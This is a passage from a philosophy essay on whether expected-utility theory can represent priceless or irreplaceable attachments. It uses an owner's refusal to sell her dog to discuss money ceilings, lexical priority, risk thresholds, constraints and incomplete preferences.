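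p × 20 + (1 − p) × 100.01 = 100

This gives p = 0.01/80.01, or about 1 in 8,000. She crosses for the $10 if the danger is smaller than that and stays put if it is greater. Someone who wouldn't cross however small the danger violates the continuity axiom, so her preferences need a different model.

Suppose a film company wants to hire Rex for a stunt and pays in advance, so that Ana keeps the fee even if he dies. If the fee adds g to her utility, she accepts any risk of his death up to g/80. For $8,000, she would accept a 10 percent chance of losing him. Her cash price for Rex is $80,000, the fee at which she would accept losing him for certain.

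### Why there may be no cash price

Ana has a cash price because each extra $1,000 is worth as much to her as the last, however rich she becomes. That is hard to believe of anyone. The first few thousand might mend her roof, but another thousand would hardly matter to her if she already had ten million. Suppose instead that money adds

50 × (1 − e^(−x/50))

where x is the sum in thousands of dollars and e is about 2.718. The first $1,000 still adds almost 1. But as x grows, e^(−x/50) shrinks towards zero, so the total gets closer and closer to 50 and never passes it. Losing Rex costs Ana 80, or 60 if she gets the duplicate in return. No sum of money can make up for either, so she has no cash price. But the utility she assigns to Rex is still only 100, and she satisfies all four axioms.

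Her attitude to small risks hardly changes. The largest risk she would accept in crossing the road for $10 falls from 1 in 8,001 to 1 in 8,002. The table shows how much risk she accepts when the film company pays in advance.

| Fee | Risk accepted if the value of money has no ceiling | Risk accepted if its value has a ceiling of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| $1,000 | 1.25% | 1.24% |
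| $10,000 | 12.5% | 11.3% |
| $80,000 | 100% | 49.9% |
| $1 million | 100% | 62.5% |

With the ceiling, Ana would not accept more than a 62.5 percent chance of losing Rex for any fee. That is still a large risk for someone who says she would never sell him. If we think a caring owner should refuse it, we have to lower the ceiling. A ceiling of 4, for example, would limit the risk she would accept to 5 percent, but then no sum of money could improve the rest of her life much.

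Rex is unsellable because the value money can add has a ceiling, not merely because each extra dollar adds less than the last. If money instead added 50 × ln(1 + x/50), where ln is the natural logarithm, each extra dollar would still add less, but the total would grow without limit, and about $198,000 would buy Rex.

Ana has a utility function but no price. She is therefore a counterexample to an argument from Leigh Thompson's 1998 book on negotiation, quoted in *Making Sense of the Sacred* (Gibson, 2011), that truly sacred values can't exist because "by definition of the utility function" everyone has a price. Continuity guarantees that, for any gain, there is a risk small enough for Ana to accept. Thompson's argument requires that some sum of money can compensate for any certain loss, which none of the axioms guarantees.

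We could add the assumption that enough money makes up for anything. That might be true of most people, but it is a claim about what they want and doesn't follow from the definition of utility. Its plausibility also depends on what the money can buy. A ceiling on the value of money makes sense if money stands for cars, cruises and fine meals, as in Chang's example, but less sense if Ana could use a billion dollars to save her brother's life and run shelters for thousands of other dogs.

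Gibson distinguishes two senses of "priceless". The crown jewels are priceless in the sense that they are extremely expensive, though a multibillionaire might still buy a few in a debt crisis. Children's love for their parents is priceless because it isn't a commodity and paying for it would be out of place. Rex could be priceless to Ana in a third sense. She could think it proper to sell a dog, and rank Rex on the same scale as money, but still find no sum large enough.

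Both of Ana's utility functions assume that a dollar is worth the same to her wherever it comes from, but a study that Gibson reports suggests that the source can matter. Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss citizens whether they would accept a toxic waste site in their community. Half agreed when nobody mentioned compensation, but only a quarter did when the offer included a large payment. The researchers concluded that people saw the payment as a bribe, which crowded out their sense of civic duty. A utility function can accommodate this if hosting the site for money is a different outcome from hosting it as a duty. Similarly, $100,000 from selling Rex might be worth less to Ana than $100,000 from an aunt's will.

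### The value of a statistical dog

As Tetlock notes, economists often point out that when resources are scarce, everything must have an implicit or explicit price. They usually work out the implicit price of a life from small risks. Suppose an injection would reduce Rex's chance of dying this year by 1 in 1,000. Losing him would lower Ana's utility by 80, so the injection raises her expected utility by 0.08, which is worth $80 to her. If 1,000 owners like her each paid $80, they would spend $80,000 and save one dog on average. For people, economists call the equivalent of this $80,000 the value of a statistical life.

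If the value of money to Ana had a ceiling of 50, she would pay 6 cents less for the injection. An economist would therefore arrive at roughly $80,000 for both versions of Ana, although one would sell Rex for that sum and the other wouldn't sell him at all. We can infer from the figure how she trades money against small risks, but not what she would accept for losing him or whether any sum would be enough.

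Governments use such figures to compare safety with other goods. Gibson cites Ezra Hauer's example of the US Federal Highway Administration considering replacing stop signs with yield signs, which would save drivers time but lead to more deaths among them. The agency valued a death at $1.5 million and an hour's delay at $6.71, so to be worthwhile the change would have had to save over 223,000 hours of driving for each extra death. Like the parents' choice of car, this implies a price, but nobody was asking a particular driver to die for $1.5 million.

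What we can infer about people's values from their behaviour also depends on what they believe about the risks. If Ana thinks that a busy road is quiet, an economist who knows the true accident rate will conclude that she cares less about Rex than she really does. Broome describes a valley where a flood will ruin the farmers on one side and enrich those on the other. Each farmer is confident that the other side will be ruined, so they all oppose works that would prevent the flood, even though they may be horrified at the thought of losing their own farms.

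Asking people directly for a price can also fail. When Dan Vadnjal and Martin O'Connor asked people in New Zealand how much money they would accept to allow development on Rangitoto, an island near Auckland, many refused to name a sum or said "infinity". Gibson thinks their refusal may express a commitment to preserving the environment rather than an attempt to get a better offer.

Such people can truthfully say that no amount of money would be enough without assigning infinite utility to the island. Poliquin's *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* comes close to the opposite conclusion. On its account, someone who seriously holds a protected value has an infinite rate of exchange between the protected good and other goods, and therefore infinite utility for it. But Ana would refuse every sum for Rex even though his utility is finite, and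 she would pay only about $80 to reduce his risk of death by 1 in 1,000.

Poliquin also repeats a warning from Baron and Leshner that if even a few people give a forest infinite value, the average willingness to pay for it will be infinite. This is a serious problem for surveys that ask how much people would accept to lose the forest, but less serious for surveys that ask how much they would pay to save it, because nobody can pay more than they have. If the utility Ana gets from money has a ceiling of 50, and the same formula describes what she loses by spending it, she would pay at most about $47,800 to save Rex from certain death. She could therefore refuse to sell him at any price and still turn down an expensive operation, without violating any axiom.

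The form of the question can also affect whether people seem willing to trade at all. Poliquin gave 76 people trades such as factory jobs against the survival of rare species. Some had said beforehand that they couldn't imagine a case in which the practice in question would be acceptable. They contradicted about 17 percent of these answers when they had to accept or reject specific trades, but only about 3 percent when they had to supply their own figure and could say "never". Poliquin suggests that the option of saying "never" may have reminded them of their values.

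### What counts as a different outcome

We expressed Ana's attachment to Rex by treating life with him and life with the duplicate as different outcomes. The freedom to distinguish outcomes in this way can also make inconsistent preferences look consistent.

Using it is sometimes plainly right. In Amartya Sen's example, as Mamou tells it, a guest chooses one of two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for the host. She takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but between the two apples she politely takes the small one. Her choices seem circular. They no longer do once we distinguish taking the big apple and leaving the host an orange from taking the big apple and leaving the host a small one.

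Ana could say something similar about a more troubling pair of choices. Suppose she turns down $100,000 for Rex. Later he falls ill, and an uncle gives her $1,000, enough to pay for an operation that could save him. She keeps the money and lets him die. She has ranked Rex above $100,000 and $1,000 above Rex, although she would rather have $100,000 than $1,000. If she replies that selling him is different from losing him to illness, the contradiction disappears. Raz's ranking, in which avoiding a naked exchange of friendship for cash comes first, works the same way. Including such differences in the outcome also allows expected-utility theory to accommodate many moral rules, because the outcome can include whether the agent has lied or betrayed someone.

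The same move can make apparent violations of independence consistent with it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of an example from the economist Maurice Allais, you draw one of 100 tickets. Most people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery in which ticket 1 pays nothing, tickets 2 to 34 pay $2,500, and the rest pay $2,400. But if tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, many people switch to preferring the chance of $2,500. Independence forbids the switch, because the only change is to tickets 35 to 100, which pay the same under both options. But we can say that winning nothing feels worse when you have given up a certain $2,400, and treat "nothing, with regret" as a separate outcome.

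Broome gives the example of Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, but chooses mountaineering over staying at home. Maurice explains that turning down mountaineering to stay at home would make him look like a coward, so home is a different outcome when the alternative is a mountain. That may be a good explanation, but Broome worries that if any difference can make a different outcome, we can excuse every circle of preferences this way, and transitivity no longer rules anything out. Suppose Ana would sell Rex for $70,000 if the breeder wore a green hat, but not for $90,000 if he wore a brown one. We could make her consistent by treating a sale to a man in a green hat as a separate outcome.

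Broome offers two ways to prevent this. Under a principle of individuation, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under a requirement of indifference, we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but a person must be indifferent between them unless the difference makes a preference rational. Either one rules out a price that depends on the hat's colour, since the colour could not justify selling Rex for $20,000 less.

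The drawback is that consistency is no longer enough to make preferences rational. Many people like decision theory because it doesn't judge an agent's ends. They follow David Hume, who wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. A moderate Humean adds only that preferences must be consistent. Broome argues that this position is unstable. If the Humean refuses to say which differences between outcomes are worth caring about, she has to allow any pattern of choices. If she does say, she is judging some preferences to be irrational in themselves, and is no longer a Humean.

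James Dreier thinks that Maurice's own attitudes can set the limit. We can ask him whether he really cares that staying at home would mean turning down a mountain. If he does, his preferences are rational. If he just hadn't noticed that they were circular, they are irrational. Dreier tests this with choices that nobody could offer, such as one between mountaineering and staying at home having turned down Rome. We could ask Ana whether she would rather lose Rex to illness and inherit $100,000 than sell him for the same sum. If she didn't care which, her talk of selling would look like an excuse.

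Mamou objects that people whose preferences seem reasonable can fail Dreier's test. His example is Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice because she gets homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home. She has no special feeling about turning down mountains, so she fails the test that Maurice passes. Dreier could ask her about more comparisons, but then she might have to consider a great many impossible choices before she could claim to be consistent. Mamou thinks decision theory assumes a description of everything relevant to the agent, and that we need a separate theory of which descriptions are legitimate. Some economists and philosophers instead accept that the axioms forbid nothing, and use expected-utility theory to organise what they know of a person's beliefs and desires rather than to test whether she is rational.

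Broome's remedies could also apply to Ana's attachment to Rex. Suppose the substitute were a perfect replica that seemed to remember every walk. Parfit thought only bad reasons could stop someone from loving a replica just as much. If that makes it irrational to prefer the original, life with Rex and life with the replica would be the same outcome under the principle of individuation, so Ana couldn't give them different numbers. Under the requirement of indifference, she could treat them as different outcomes but would have to give them the same number. Grau thinks her attachment to the original is neither rational nor irrational. If so, it isn't clear what either remedy would require of her.

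## Preference models that refuse some trades

Even if Ana would not sell Rex for any sum, the standard model can still imply that she should accept a large chance of losing him for a big enough fee. If we think she should refuse such deals outright, we have to change the model.

### Infinite utility

The simplest change is to give life with Rex infinite utility. No finite gain can then match him, so Ana turns down every sum. But she also loses the ability to choose sensibly between ways of saving him. Suppose Rex has swallowed a fish hook. One vet offers an operation with a 90 percent chance of saving him, and another charges the same for one with a 50 percent chance. The expected utilities are equal:

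0.9 × ∞ = 0.5 × ∞ = ∞

Ana therefore has no preference between the two vets, though anyone who cared about Rex would choose the first.

Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* describes the same problem with infinite losses. A doctor has three medicines for a disease that is fatal without treatment. All three cure it, but the first has a 20 percent chance of causing a fatal reaction, the second a 1 percent chance, and the third a tiny chance. If a death is infinitely bad, each medicine has an expected utility of minus infinity, so the doctor may give any of them. Two deaths would also be no worse than one, unless we introduced larger infinities.

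The model doesn't even guarantee that Ana will keep Rex. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the breeder will change their mind and bring him back, selling him also has infinite expected utility, so the model ranks it equal to keeping him.

### Lexical priority

We can avoid these ties by giving each outcome two numbers instead of one, the first for how things go for Rex and the second for everything else. Under this rule, called lexical priority, Ana compares options by the first number and uses the second only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters are the same. To evaluate a lottery, she calculates the expected value of each number separately.

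If Rex's survival counts as 1 and his death as 0, the two operations have first numbers of 0.9 and 0.5, and Ana chooses the better vet. If the vets were equally good, she would choose the cheaper one. The model also ranks losing two dogs as worse than losing one, if both dogs count towards the first number.

In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed what remains of expected-utility theory without the continuity axiom. As *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) states his theorem, preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence exactly when a list of utilities compared in this dictionary order represents them. A list with only one entry gives the standard model. So if Ana gives up continuity and keeps the other three axioms, she has to rank at least some options lexically.

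Now suppose someone offers her $1 million to do something that adds one chance in a trillion to Rex's risk of dying. With money in thousands of dollars, and ignoring the risks he faces anyway, her options are:

- Refuse: (1, 0)
- Accept: (0.999999999999, 1,000)

The first number is higher if she refuses, so she gives up the million, and would give up a billion too. In Martin Smith's more ordinary example, a friend feels a headache coming on and you could drive to the pharmacy for painkillers. If lives have lexical priority over headaches, you must stay at home however many friends have headaches, because the drive might kill someone.

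The second number would rarely affect Ana's choices, because two options almost never carry exactly the same risk to Rex. She would choose the pair of shoes that gripped the pavement better if he pulled at the lead, and the job whose commute left him alone for fewer minutes. Loving parents don't live like this, and Baron and Leshner found that many people with protected values don't either.

The model is also awkward for anyone who loves more than one individual. If Ana's brother ranks above Rex, she must sacrifice Rex to reduce her brother's risk of death by one in a trillion. If he ranks below Rex, she must sacrifice him for an equally small reduction in Rex's risk, which is worse. She could put them on the same level, but then their interests trade off against each other at some rate, as in the standard model.

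Smith suggests a more sympathetic reading of lexical priority. We can think that headaches matter only once we have taken appropriate precautions against anyone's death, without thinking that a death is infinitely worse than a headache. Similarly, Ana might care about money only when Rex is safe. This sounds much more like an ordinary owner, but "safe" can't mean "free from all risk", because then nothing would ever count as safe.

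### Ignoring small risks

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three ways of applying a lexical rule when we don't know what will happen. First, the rule could forbid any risk of the loss, which leads to the problems above. Second, it could apply only when the loss is certain, which it hardly ever is. Under this version, Ana would refuse to sell Rex to someone who was sure to kill him, but might accept a 99.9 percent chance of his death if the price were high enough. Third, the rule could apply only when the probability of the loss is above some threshold.

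Suppose Ana ranks Rex lexically above money but ignores any risk to him below one in a million. She can now cross a quiet road and still refuse every offer for him. But small risks add up. If she takes a million independent risks, each just under the threshold, the chance that at least one of them kills Rex is about

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 = 0.63, or 63 percent

If the film company offers Ana a cent a take for a million takes with Rex, each with a risk of just under one in a million, she ignores the risk each time and accepts. Over all the takes, she accepts a 63 percent chance of losing him for at most $10,000. Under the standard model, an Ana who would sell Rex for $80,000 would want about eight cents a take and would turn the work down. The rule that was meant to protect Rex therefore leads her to take risks with him that an owner with a price would refuse.

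Each take is permissible by itself, but a contract for all of them would be forbidden, because it carries a 63 percent risk. Huemer thinks this violates a plausible principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong", which says that if each of two acts is permissible whether or not you do the other, it should be permissible to do both.

If Ana applied the threshold to her total risk instead, she would eventually have to keep Rex indoors. If an ordinary walk has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing him, a thousand walks would use up her allowance. Whether she could take him out today would depend on how often she took him out last year, and perhaps on how often her brother did. Huemer makes the same point about criminal trials. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of a defendant's innocence was a thousand times smaller than the threshold, after millions of trials their total risk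 of having convicted an innocent person would almost certainly exceed it.

Another proposal limits the risk to each individual. It doesn't help with the film company, because all million takes endanger the same dog, even though it seems to fit Ana's concern for one dog rather than a total. Huemer also shows that it can lead to terrible choices when many people are at risk. He imagines a soldier who could end a war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. The soldier could instead let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. A limit of 10 percent per person would forbid the shooting but allow the destruction of a city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10 percent chance of dying.

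Another problem with thresholds is that the answer depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. To adapt an example of Martin Smith's, suppose Ana has a jar of 10 million dog treats, 20 of which contain poison. The chance that a random treat kills Rex is two in a million, so she mustn't give him one. But if we list each poisoned treat as a separate outcome, each has a chance of one in 10 million, and she may ignore them all. If we also list the good treats separately, every outcome falls below the threshold and she has nothing left to base a decision on. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) discusses this problem as "partition sensitivity". The standard model avoids it because dividing an outcome doesn't change the probability-weighted average.

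Smith's solution is to let people ignore abnormal risks instead of improbable ones. An event is abnormal, in his sense, if it would need a special explanation. If a car mounted the pavement and hit Rex, we would ask whether the driver had fainted or the brakes had failed. But if Ana took a treat at random from a jar she knew contained some poisoned treats, and got a poisoned one, no special explanation would be needed. She may therefore ignore the risk of the car but not the risk of poison, however we divide up the treats.

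This fits the way people think about everyday dangers rather well, but it doesn't make the dangers add up properly. On Smith's account, it is exactly as abnormal for at least one of two things to happen as it is for the less abnormal one to happen. If it would be abnormal for Rex to die in any particular take of the film, it would be just as abnormal for him to die at some point in a million takes. Ana could then consistently accept the whole contract, because she could ignore the 63 percent risk as well. Smith allows people to ignore such risks but doesn't require it, so Ana could still refuse, but she would need some other reason. Smith's later paper *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers three objections from Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson and suggests ways of modifying the theory.

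### Forbidden acts

We could limit what Ana may do instead of changing how she ranks outcomes. She has a list of forbidden acts, including selling Rex, and she chooses the remaining act with the highest expected utility.

Suppose the value of money has no ceiling for Ana, and the breeder offers her $200,000 for Rex. Selling him has a utility of 220 (20 for life without a dog and 200 for the money), while keeping him has a utility of 100. She keeps him anyway because selling is on the list. Crossing the road for $10 isn't on the list, so she still does it when the danger is small enough. This reproduces the behaviour of parents who would never sell their daughter but do drive her to the cinema.

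Such a constraint differs from lexical priority, even when both lead to the same refusal. With lexical priority, Ana refuses to sell Rex because she considers losing him worse than losing any amount of money. With the constraint, she refuses even though she thinks selling him would have the better outcome. Martin Smith notes that some people might similarly think that enough headaches would be worse than a death, but that we would still be obliged to choose the headaches.

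But the constraint doesn't change her ranking of outcomes, which is strange for someone who loves her dog. Suppose Ana has insured Rex for $200,000. If a burglar took him, she would get the money without selling him, and the outcome would again be worth 220. The constraint may also forbid her to arrange the burglary, but her ranking still gives her reason to hope for one. We could prevent this by capping the value of money again. Her utility function would then already explain why she won't sell Rex, and we would need the constraint only for other cases.

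We could also replace the constraint with a low utility for having sold Rex, so that Ana's utility depended partly on what she decided, as someone's did in Chen and Schonger's example. This would rule out a sale at every price only if the value of money had a ceiling, because otherwise enough money would outweigh any finite penalty. If selling him lowered Ana's utility by an extra 1,000, the breeder would have to pay over $1 million, but she would then sell.

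A list of forbidden acts also has to cover acts that may or may not turn out to be forbidden ones. A ban on causing Rex's death is harder to apply than a ban on selling him. Selling a dog is usually easy to recognise, but the film company is asking Ana to let Rex do a stunt that might kill him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* observes that ethical debates often focus on cases with known outcomes, and that the resulting principles are hard to extend to risks.

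Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this difficulty for absolute moral prohibitions in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, as summarised in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008), a skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. We can save them only by shooting him, and we don't know whether he is doing it on purpose. Jackson and Smith assume that an absolutist would forbid killing him if he isn't. If the prohibition applies whenever there is any chance that he isn't, we must let the ten people die unless we are certain that he is acting on purpose.

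A threshold brings back the problem of adding up, because it can permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. Suppose that we may shoot a skier who threatens ten people if the chance that he means no harm is below 5 percent. Two skiers on different slopes each threaten ten people, and each has an independent 4 percent chance of meaning no harm. We may shoot each of them considered alone, but the chance that at least one means no harm is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96, or 7.8 percent, so we may not shoot both. Huemer points out that many absolutists would allow the killing of a skier who threatened people unintentionally, so he prefers the example of punishing the innocent, to which the same arithmetic applies.

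It is also hard to say where a threshold should be. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney asks why it should be fine to go to a football game if there is a 27 percent chance that you promised to help a friend paint her house, but strictly wrong if the chance is 28 percent. He tries to derive the threshold from the almost universally accepted principle that nobody should choose a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives you at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a better one.

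Tarsney gives the game a value of 20 and painting a value of 5 if you made no promise to paint. If you did promise, keeping the promise is infinitely good and breaking it is infinitely bad. Let p be the probability that you promised. Painting then has a probability of p of reaching a value of at least 20, and the game has a probability of 1 − p. If p is at least one half, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach that value or any other, so you should paint.

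The derivation assumes that keeping a promise is infinitely good, not just that breaking one is infinitely bad. If keeping the promise had an ordinary value of 5, the game would always offer some chance of reaching 20, which painting would not, so painting would dominate only if the promise were certain. A threshold of one half would also be far too lenient for Ana, who wouldn't hand Rex to a stranger with a 49 percent chance of being cruel to dogs.

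### Leaving some options unranked

The models so far assume that Ana has a complete ranking. Many decision theorists find completeness the least convincing of the axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called it "very dubious" whether completeness is an appropriate idealisation (quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*). Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of the theory that doesn't need it. He thought all the axioms were inaccurate descriptions of real people, but completeness was hard to accept even as a standard for rational ones.

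In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001) showed that, under certain technical conditions, a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences. An agent ranks one option at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set. If one option has higher expected utility on some functions and lower on others, she neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them, since indifference requires equal expected utility on every function.

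Suppose Ana has a second dog, Fido, and both dogs have eaten rat poison. The clinic has only enough antidote to save one. She loves Rex for their long history together, but Fido is young and has his life ahead of him. We can represent her with two new utility functions, one for each concern. On both, each $1,000 still adds 1, so $10 adds 0.01.

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
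| Save Rex | 100 | 80 |
| Save Fido | 80 | 100 |
| Save Fido and gain $10 | 80.01 | 100.01 |
| Save Fido and gain $30,000 | 110 | 130 |

The functions disagree about the two dogs, so Ana has no preference. They would still disagree if the clinic took $10 off the bill for treating Fido. Since this small bonus doesn't settle her choice, she isn't indifferent, as in Raz's example of choosing between law and music. Philosophers call such a bonus a sweetener, so we can call this the sweetening test. In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) describes preferences that don't respond to mild sweetening, and says that the state of mind behind them may be "tortured ambivalence".

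The model seems right to distinguish Ana at the clinic from someone who can't decide between two identical tins of soup. But it still implies that she should accept a large enough sweetener. If saving Fido comes with more than $20,000, it ranks above saving Rex on both functions, so she should take the money and let Rex die. We could add functions that put a ceiling on the value of money, and then no sum would be enough.

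Incompleteness explains less well why Ana refuses the breeder. Suppose her set contains one function on which the value of money has no upper limit and another on which it never exceeds 50. If the breeder offers $200,000, the first function ranks selling Rex above keeping him and the second ranks it below. Ana then has no preference between the two, so she may refuse. But she may also accept, and the model doesn't explain why she refuses immediately. She would rank keeping Rex above every offer only if every function in the set did, and then her preference for keeping him would explain the refusal without incompleteness.

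### Parity

In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) thinks that choices like the one at the clinic don't have to involve a gap in the ranking. She applies the sweetening test to careers in accounting and skydiving, and concludes that neither is better and that they aren't equal. She needs a further argument to show that they are comparable before she can say they are on a par.

Chang's argument starts by comparing Mozart with Talentlessi, a hopeless artist she invented. Mozart was clearly the greater creative genius. A series of artists, each slightly better than the last, could lead from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. If we can compare one artist in the series with Mozart, we should also be able to compare the next, who is only slightly better. So Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, though neither is better and they aren't equally good.

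Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's argument looks like the puzzle about the heap of sand. Taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but it doesn't follow that a single grain is a heap. "Comparable with Mozart" may be vague in the same way. Chang anticipated this objection and argued that the phrase isn't vague, but Elson disagrees.

Chang also tries to show that the hard cases aren't merely vague. If it is unclear whether a man is bald, we can stipulate that he is, and no substantive question remains. But if Ana stipulated that saving Rex counts as better, she would still want to know which dog to save. This seems true, though it might also be true if the two options were incomparable.

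We can't tell from Ana's preferences whether saving Rex and saving Fido are on a par or incomparable, because the two utility functions give the same conflicting rankings in either case. *Hard Choices Made Harder* distinguishes both of these claims about value from ambivalence, which is a state of the person choosing. Ana could be ambivalent without holding any view about how the values of the two dogs' lives are related.

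### Taking the sugar

Incomplete preferences become more puzzling when Ana doesn't know which option is which. In a version of Hare's puzzle, floodwater is rising around two identical crates, and she has time to lift only one. A coin toss decided which crate holds Rex and which holds Fido. Someone has taped a $10 note to the left crate.

Either crate gives her an even chance of saving each dog. On the first function, the left crate has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100.01 + 0.5 × 80.01 = 90.01, and the right crate has 90. The second function gives the same totals, so on both functions she should take the left crate, the one with the money.

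But if she could see inside, the $10 would make no difference. If Fido were on the left, she would have no preference between Fido with $10 and Rex. If Rex were on the left, she would have no preference between Rex with $10 and Fido. She knows before she lifts anything that she would lose her preference for the left crate on learning how the coin fell, whichever way it landed, so the preference may seem odd.

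Hare concludes that she should take the sugar, and he seems right, because the left crate gives her the same chance of saving each dog, plus $10. A person who thought about the $10 might have one thought too many, but she would have no reason to choose the crate without it. Still, the case shows that we can't simply extend a plausible rule for choices under certainty to choices under risk. *Hard Choices Made Harder* argues that no decision theory for ambivalent agents can satisfy all of a small set of plausible constraints.

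### Swapping down

A more practical objection is that incomplete preferences can lead Ana to lose money for nothing. The clinic offers $10 off if she books Fido's treatment before noon, and she does so. Then she thinks of Rex's face and changes the booking to him, which cancels the discount. This goes against none of her preferences, because she has none between saving Rex and saving Fido with the $10 discount. An hour later she changes it back to Fido, which also goes against none of her preferences. But she is now saving Fido without the discount, which both functions rank below her original booking.

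This is a kind of money pump. It differs from the one for circular preferences because Ana never prefers the next option to the one she has. Her preferences permit each swap but don't require it. Defenders of completeness, including Gustafsson, reply that a rational person's preferences shouldn't even permit such a loss.

Ana can avoid it by remembering what she has passed up. Once she has given up Fido with $10, she refuses to end up with anything she ranks below it. She may still change the booking to Rex, but not then back to Fido at the full price. A discussion of the forum post *Why Not Subagents* considers a policy of this sort, the "Caprice Rule", and concludes that someone who follows it can avoid such losses without having complete preferences. But she can't treat each choice in isolation. For example, if Ana could foresee that the clinic would later force her to switch back, she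 should leave the booking alone.

The drawback of this reply is that what Ana may do depends on her past as well as her current options. Another owner, who had never received the discount, could switch from Rex to Fido when Ana could not, even though the two women had the same preferences and options. Some decision theorists will dislike this, since the $10 is gone either way. The drawback seems modest, though. People often keep to a decision because they have already given something up for it, and under the rule Ana has to do so only when she would otherwise end up with something plainly worse than she had.

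### The same patterns without love

Choices that have nothing to do with love can pass the sweetening test, in which a small improvement to one option leaves the choice unsettled. An extra $10 a year doesn't decide between a career in accounting and one in skydiving, even for someone who has tried neither and cares about neither. A rental company may have no preference between a roomier van and a more fuel-efficient one, and still have none if one of them comes with free floor mats.

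A person can give something lexical priority without loving it. Huemer imagines a donor who gives artistic masterpieces priority over relieving poverty, however many lives poverty relief would greatly improve. If the donor also refuses to ignore small chances, they give all their money to art schools, because any student there might produce a masterpiece. The donor could follow this rule out of conviction and still find every painting boring. A person can also obey a constraint without caring about what it protects. For example, a museum guard who is forbidden to sell a portrait may dislike it and obey the rule to keep his job.

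None of these rules, by itself, makes Rex irreplaceable either. Suppose the first number in Ana's lexical ranking counts the living dogs in her care. She would turn down $1 million for a one-in-a-trillion risk to Rex's life, but she would trade him to the breeder for two duplicates because that would raise the count. She would refuse that trade only if the first number depended on Rex in particular, and an ordinary utility function can do that too.

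Someone can also care deeply without fitting any of the stricter models. If Ana sold Rex to pay for her brother's operation, after selling the car and borrowing all she could, she would break a rule against selling him and show that Rex had no absolute priority over what money could buy. She might still care enough to drive past the breeder's house every week to see whether Rex was in the yard.

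## What a preference ranking leaves out of caring

The museum guard's other choices would probably show that he dislikes the portrait he protects, since he wouldn't hang it in his own living room. But two people can care about different things and still make the same choices in every situation, including every gamble.

### Two nurses with one utility function

Tess and Petra are nurses looking after two patients, Abe and Bea. Let a stand for Abe's welfare and b for Bea's. The same utility function fits both nurses:

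u = a + b

Tess wants total welfare to be as high as possible. Abe and Bea matter to her only because their welfare adds to the total. Petra wants Abe to do well for his sake and Bea to do well for hers, and she cares about them equally.

Suppose both patients have swallowed poison and the ward has one dose of antidote. A patient who recovers has a welfare of 50, and one who dies has 0. Saving Abe gives 50 + 0 and saving Bea gives 0 + 50, so neither nurse has a preference. If the antidote would also ease Bea's backache, adding 1, both nurses would give it to her. If they could split the dose, with a 60 percent chance that both patients live and a 40 percent chance that both die, the expected utility would be 0.6 × 100 = 60, so both nurses would split it.

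No other gamble would separate them either, because for any lottery

sum of p(i) × (a(i) + b(i)) = sum of p(i) × a(i) + sum of p(i) × b(i)

The left side is the expected total, which is all Tess wants to know. The right side is the sum of what Petra can expect for Abe and what she can expect for Bea. The two sides are always equal.

But if the nurses can save only one patient, Tess feels no conflict. The total is the same whoever dies, so she loses nothing she wanted. Petra feels conflicted, and she grieves for the patient she doesn't save.

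The formula's two terms don't show that Petra has two concerns, because we could call their total t and write u = t, which gives every outcome the same number as before. We also can't tell from the number what Petra feels. An outcome in which Abe is well and Bea is dead scores 50, and so does one in which both live on in poor health with a welfare of 25 each. Petra would feel relief and grief together in the first case and steady worry in the second.

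The example also shows a limit of the swap test for fungibility. Swapping Abe and Bea changes neither nurse's utility, so the test counts Abe and Bea as fungible for both nurses. That is right for Tess but wrong for Petra, because Bea's recovery balances Abe's death in her ranking without making up for it. We can conclude that Rex and the duplicate aren't fungible for Ana because she ranks life with Rex higher, but an equal ranking of two outcomes doesn't show that the individuals in them are fungible. Parents who love two children equally would rank losing one as just as bad as losing the other, yet nobody would call their children interchangeable.

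Petra's grief need not affect her choices. If she spent an afternoon at Abe's grave when she could have been making Bea more comfortable, u = a + b would no longer describe her. But she can also grieve while she changes Bea's dressings. She may be crying as she does it, in which case we can tell her from Tess by her behaviour. But people don't usually choose crying from a set of options, so a preference ranking leaves it out.

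### Indifference and ambivalence

Richard Yetter Chappell uses this kind of difference to defend utilitarianism, traditionally the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. Critics complain that utilitarians treat people as mere receptacles for happiness, so that losing one person doesn't matter if another gains the same happiness. *Value Receptacles* (Chappell 2015) puts the complaint in its most forceful form with a character called Connie the Consequentialist, who has enough anti-venom to save one of two poison victims pleading with her. She sees that total happiness will be the same whichever she saves, so she feels completely indifferent, as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens.

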